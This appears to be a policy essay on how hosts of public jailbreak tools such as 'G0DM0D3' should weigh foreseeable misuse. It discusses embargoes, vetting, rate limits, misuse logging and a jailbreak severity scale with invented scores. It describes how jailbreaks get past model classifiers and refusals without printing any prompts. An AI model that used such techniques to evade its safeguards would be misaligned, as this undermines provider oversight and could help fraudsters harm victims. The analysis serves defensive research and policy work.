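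Foreseeable misuse should count against the host according to how much the page adds to it and how easily the host could have avoided adding it. Foreseeability alone can't condemn the page, or nobody could publish a chemistry textbook. Suppose 10,000 people use a page in a month, and 100 of them want help writing a fraudulent letter. If 80 of them would otherwise have got an equally good letter from an altered open model, the page has made a difference to the other 20. If the host could have stopped those 20 by leaving out one new prompt that researchers hardly needed, it is hard to see what his defence would be. He has a much better defence if he could have stopped them only by closing a page from which thousands of people learned something.

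Someone might argue that he also wronged the victims of the other 80, since a getaway driver isn't innocent just because the robbers could have hired somebody else. This argument is convincing when the helper knows what the robbers are doing. It is less convincing for a host who offers the same thing to everybody and doesn't know which visitors are criminals, because the same reasoning would make search engines and public libraries accomplices.

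The host's responsibility therefore depends a good deal on what he knows. If a bank sends him evidence that fraudsters are using a particular prompt, misuse is no longer just a possibility, and leaving the prompt up is a decision to keep helping them. A host who avoids learning of misuse by keeping no records and publishing no address deserves no credit for his ignorance. Keeping records has drawbacks for honest visitors, but wanting to avoid bad news isn't a good reason not to keep them.

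Disclaimers like the one in Pliny's documentation, or the clause in OpenAI's contract that makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", can settle who pays among the people who agreed to them, but they don't affect the rights of a fraud victim who agreed to nothing. A visitor who uses the tool to commit fraud can be wholly to blame for the fraud, while the host is still to blame for making it easy and the provider for ignoring a report when acting on it would have prevented the fraud.

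A disclaimer also shows that the host foresaw the misuse. If he warns visitors not to use the page for crime and then adds a stronger prompt every month, the warning counts against him. It won't deter a fraudster, who already plans to break more serious rules, and on G0DM0D3 the tagline "LIBERATED AI CHAT" undercuts it. A disclaimer can still help honest visitors, many of whom don't know that a single run breaks several companies' rules and that they could lose their own account for it. A host should tell them this before asking for a key.

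## How hosting choices change the risk

The host of a public jailbreak tool chooses which models it reaches, what visitors can ask, what they get back, who can use it and when to switch it off. Because of these choices, two pages can run the same jailbreak and do very different amounts of harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, makes a distinction that is useful for judging them, between information that merely documents a weakness and information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to exploit it. A page like G0DM0D3 reduces all three, but a host can design a page that helps attackers far less and keeps much of its value to defenders.

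### Models, requests and answers

Leaving the newest commercial models out of a public jailbreak tool removes most of the help it gives attackers, who can already run weaker open models without refusals. It also makes the tool less useful to buyers and researchers, because those are the models they most want to test.

A host who offers only open models may still be offering a powerful one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu AI. The model produced working exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's Mythos. After Anthropic altered the weights to remove the refusals, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so these figures need outside checks. Tom's Hardware adds that running the altered model at a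 workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. Few people have that at home, so a web page that ran the model for them would greatly widen access, even though anyone can download the weights.

A host can also demonstrate a jailbreak on a small open model, where visitors would see the attack work but get nothing useful from it. Endgame, a security company that later joined Elastic, took a similar approach when it released software that altered malicious programs until antivirus models missed them. According to Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, the software targeted a model that resembled commercial antivirus products without copying any of them, and Endgame published the best known defence alongside it. This approach fails if the same jailbreak also works on Claude or GPT, so the host should test for that privately first.

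Visitors to G0DM0D3 choose the request, and the page supplies the jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of classifiers in a demo where it set the questions and entrants supplied the jailbreak. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that the demo had eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and was due to close on 10 February. Entrants had to find one jailbreak that beat every level. Because they couldn't choose the questions, they couldn't use the page for other requests, such as writing a phishing email.

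A more cautious host could offer only harmless test requests, like the math word problems about bombs that Nikolić and colleagues used. This protects potential victims almost completely, because the answers wouldn't help a criminal. However, a small firm then couldn't use the tool to try requests that its own customers might send.

Harmless tests can also mislead. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. Some jailbreaks only get requests within that margin through. A page with only harmless tests would count such a jailbreak as a success and might report that Fable 5's safeguards had been defeated, even though the classifiers were still blocking all the harmful requests they are meant to block.

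The host can show scores and keep the answers hidden. MLCommons' *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* describes a test of this kind, which runs attacks that are already public and reports a "resilience gap":

gap = share of safe answers normally − share of safe answers under attack

Suppose Model A's share of safe answers falls from 95% to 80% under attack, and Model B's falls from 70% to 62%. Model B has the smaller gap, 8 points against 15, but it gives unsafe answers 38% of the time under attack, compared with 20% for Model A. So the host should publish each model's share of safe answers with and without the attack, as well as the gap.

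*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) argues against reporting a single success rate, because it combines how fully the model complied, how harmful the answer was, how many resources the attack took and how much the test settings affected the result. It recommends reporting these separately, along with a curve of successes against the number of attempts. A buyer could then distinguish a model that keeps refusing from one that complies on the tenth attempt. The host should also report how accurate the jailbroken model's answers are, since a jailbreak can reduce accuracy. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a hard science test from 74% to as low as 32%, a relative drop of about 57%, known as the jailbreak tax.

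If the tool shows only scores and hides the models' answers, honest visitors such as journalists can't tell whether a "success" was a full answer or a vague paragraph that an automatic judge misread. Hiding the answers also doesn't protect anyone if visitors can submit their own jailbreaks for harmful requests, because an attacker could adjust a prompt until its score rose, then run it somewhere else and read the answer. Even a plain table of results shows attackers which model to try, so a host should hold back a bad score until the provider has had time to act on it.

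### New techniques and released code

Holding a new technique under embargo protects the users of every affected model, though it means the page is always a little out of date for honest visitors. The embargo fails if the host lifts it when one company has blocked the prompt but other companies' models still answer it. Offering the technique only against models that block it would let a buyer confirm the repair, but if the page shows the prompt, visitors can copy it and use it on models that still answer it.

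Providers may also want reports of jailbreaks that are already public. One stated aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to provide a central, legitimate channel for reporting them.

These restrictions apply only to people who use the host's own copy. Once the code is public, anyone can delete a filter, a delay or a daily limit and put the result online under another name. The host has to keep anything it wants to control on a server, including new prompts, paid accounts and visitors' records. A host could release the comparison software and keep the prompts private, which would fit Happe and Cito's distinction between general tools and specific attacks.

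Keeping the prompts on the server hides them from visitors, but the server then has to combine them with each visitor's request and send the result to the model. Either the visitor trusts the host with an API key, or the host pays for the requests and is accountable to the provider for what every visitor does. G0DM0D3 avoids both problems by running in the browser, but this lets any visitor read its prompts.

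### Who gets in, and on whose account

Open access lets students, small firms and fraudsters alike use the page without explaining why. A host can instead require registration. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a page where registered researchers can have models' responses scored. The page keeps a history of each person's tests and marks the results that reach the threshold for a bounty. Requiring an email address won't keep out a fraudster, who can get another in a minute, but it lets the host cut off an account that keeps asking for phishing emails. Registration will also deter some honest researchers, especially those who worry about legal action from a provider.

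Vetting means finding out who people are and what they plan to test before letting them in. In its notes on Fable 5, Anthropic gives the main reason for vetting, which is that professional testers do much the same things as criminals and differ in who they are and whose permission they have. It expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts. It has made exceptions before, and said in May 2025 that it let some users reach models without its classifiers. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered participants early access to an unreleased safety system and up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

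A vetted researcher can still leak a prompt or lose a password. Vetting can also keep out people who deserve access, such as a talented newcomer with a pseudonym, because reviewers will find it easiest to approve applicants with a known employer and a list of publications. The principles that Elastic republished describe Endgame's practice of including people with no stake in a release when debating it, which would help here too.

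The host's choice of whose account sends the requests determines whom a provider can stop. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned and linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A ban of this kind blocks one visitor if each uses their own API key, but it blocks everyone if they share the host's. A shared key spares honest visitors the expense and the risk to their own accounts, but it also offers fraudsters the anonymity that Kriminal sells.

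Anthropic's bug bounty requires testers to create accounts with a HackerOne email address and to use a label that includes their HackerOne name. A host could ask providers to accept a similar arrangement for vetted researchers, so that providers could tell an approved test from an attack.

Rate limits work best against jailbreaks that often fail. If attempts are independent and a prompt works 3% of the time, a visitor limited to ten attempts a day has a 26% chance of getting an answer on the first day and a 78% chance by the fifth. A limit does almost nothing against a prompt that works every time, because a fraudster may need only one scam letter. The limit hinders honest testers more, since a fair comparison of fifty models takes hundreds of requests. A host could give registered testers a higher limit if their requests pass through the host's server and the host can count them.

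### Records, complaints and closing the page

Without records, a host can't tell whether fraudsters are using the page, but keeping everything creates a collection of private questions, working jailbreaks and dangerous answers that someone could steal. Keeping limited records is a reasonable compromise.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method that produces records of about the right length. After each response, Anthropic's system instructs Claude to record whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A host could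 keep similar records for a few weeks and discard the text of conversations that raised no concern.

The host would still have to read the flagged requests. Suppose a page receives 10,000 innocent requests and 100 harmful ones. Given its error rates, the method would flag about 78 of the harmful requests and 100 of the innocent ones, so more than half the flags would be wrong. A jailbreak page would probably do worse, because honest testers type alarming things on purpose. Visitors should know before they start that a person may read what they write.

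Providers run their own monitoring, but each sees only the requests sent to its own models. If somebody sends the same request to fifty companies, each may see one odd question. Only the host or an intermediary such as OpenRouter can see the pattern.

A contact for complaints doesn't inconvenience honest visitors, but somebody has to read the messages. Anthropic says it is creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A volunteer host can't do that, but can let a second person disable a prompt while the host is asleep. Companies may also abuse the contact, for instance by calling a page dangerous because they dislike their score. The host should ask for evidence about a particular prompt, and could publish how many removal requests arrived and how many succeeded.

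Ideally, a host writes the conditions for removal before launch, when there is no audience to disappoint. The host could promise to disable a prompt if there is credible evidence that someone is using it to do serious harm, or if it turns out to give visitors abilities they couldn't get from an open model. The page should also close automatically if nobody has maintained it for, say, 90 days, because nobody may be reading complaints. Closing the page prevents honest researchers from repeating their tests, but the host can leave old results online after removing the prompts. It also doesn't delete copies stored elsewhere, so these conditions are most useful for prompts and accounts that never left the server.

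### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Several of these rules depend on how serious a jailbreak is, but there was no agreed way to measure that when the government acted against Fable 5. Two weeks after the order, CNAS (2026) still described the exact severity of the jailbreak involved as contested. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

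The scale has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist, including weaker AI models. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the answers that work.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. If it helps with only one software flaw, it scores 0.
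- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once he has it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public one receives the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential receives 0.

Assessors add up the four scores and convert the sum to a level. They can then raise the level, for example if nobody can repair the flaw soon, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is 0, they stop there and record CJS-0.

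Capability gain changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it just before then, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. A model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner detects it. Similarly, a prompt on a jailbreak page may become less serious as open models improve, and more serious when the host adds a stronger commercial model.

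The scores in this example are invented. A researcher finds a jailbreak that gives attackers moderate help with several tasks and reports it privately. Later, a host puts the same jailbreak into an open tool that runs it with one click. Anthropic's top score for capability gain is 4, and the example assumes the same maximum on the other axes.

| Axis | Reported privately | Open one-click tool |
|---|---|---|
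| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 5 | 12 |

The model's abilities are the same in both columns, so all seven extra points come from hosting: the page supplies the skilled prompting, and anyone can find it. The sums are not CJS levels, and a total of 12 doesn't mean 2.4 times the danger of a total of 5. If capability gain were 0, scoring would stop at CJS-0 in both cases, and the tool would add nothing on this scale.

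Hosting adds much less risk when the prompt is already public. Suppose, again with invented scores, that the same jailbreak had been on a forum for months and took some skill to use. It might score 2, 2, 2 and 4, a sum of 10, and the one-click tool would raise that to 12. But a small increase is little reassurance if the prompt was already severe. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own examples include a publicly shared prompt, rated CJS-4, that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

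The scale omits several things that matter for a public page. It covers only cyber misuse, so it doesn't apply to jailbreaks for biological weapons, and Anthropic puts ordinary fraud outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. It also measures capability gain largely by what the output does for experts, whereas a public page mostly helps people with little skill. A tool that gave thousands of beginners something every expert already had could score 0, which would end the assessment. No axis counts how many companies' models a prompt works on, which a host with fifty models needs to know.

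Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that can change a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. (CVSS is the standard 0-to-10 scale for rating software flaws.) The newsletter also questions whether people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. Its author helped found a rival scoring project, but the objection is fair. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic.

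The work has since moved beyond one company. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework with four very similar components. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that each component runs from 0 to 3, so the 4s in the example would not fit, and the open tool could total at most 10. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. It adds that a jailbreak scored 0 can still be harmful, but is left to a platform's ordinary policies. The framework again covers only cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Because the Forum is an industry body, developers are still grading their own products, although they have to agree with their competitors.

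### Three designs compared

The table compares an open tool like G0DM0D3, a tool for vetted researchers, and a page that shows only scores on harmless tests. The entries describe a sensible version of each.

| | Open tool with full answers | Scores on harmless tests | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Any the visitor can pay for | Any the host can test | Any, with extra care over the newest |
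| Requests | Visitor's own | Fixed harmless set | Researcher's own, within an agreed plan |
| What the user sees | Full answers | Scores, accuracy and model versions | Full answers, with rules for storing them |
| New techniques | Available at once | Host tests privately and publishes scores after the embargo | Available to researchers during the embargo |
| Who can use it | Anyone | Anyone | Approved researchers |
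| API key | Visitor's | Host's | Researcher's, labelled as a tester's |
| Rate limits | Only those of the intermediary or provider | Hardly needed | Set for each project |
| Records | Few or none | Test results only | A short record for each researcher |
| Complaints and removal | Host can close the page but not the copies | Host corrects or withdraws a score | Host suspends a person or a prompt |
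| Cost to honest users | Money and risk to their accounts | No full answers and no tests of their own | Time and privacy, and some never get in |
| Likeliest failure | Criminals get the same answers | Scores mislead buyers or guide attackers | Leaks and favouritism |

Pliny and others who favour open release would accept the open tool. They would probably consider the score page better than nothing and dislike vetted access most, because it conflicts with BT6's open-data rule and lets somebody decide who gets access.

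People who want providers to be told about a jailbreak before the public would accept vetted access, and would accept the score page if it respected the embargo. They could accept the open tool if it were used to compare ordinary answers or to run prompts that every affected provider has blocked. They would object to it running a new universal jailbreak, however useful some visitors found the answers.

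Supporters of restriction would reject the open tool. Thompson objected to releasing attack tools to the whole internet, which neither of the other designs does. Fussell already expects leading research to move into closed groups, so vetted access would suit him. Both might still want the group to stay small. In the invented example, a vetted tool might score 2, 2, 4 and 1, for a total of 9, because anyone who gets in or steals a password can use the technique just as easily.

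A host can publish each model's scores, keep the prompts hidden, and let a few approved outsiders, including at least one known critic of the companies, run the prompts and check the results. That would answer much of Pliny's complaint about companies that judge their own contests, and no visitor could use the page to write a phishing email.
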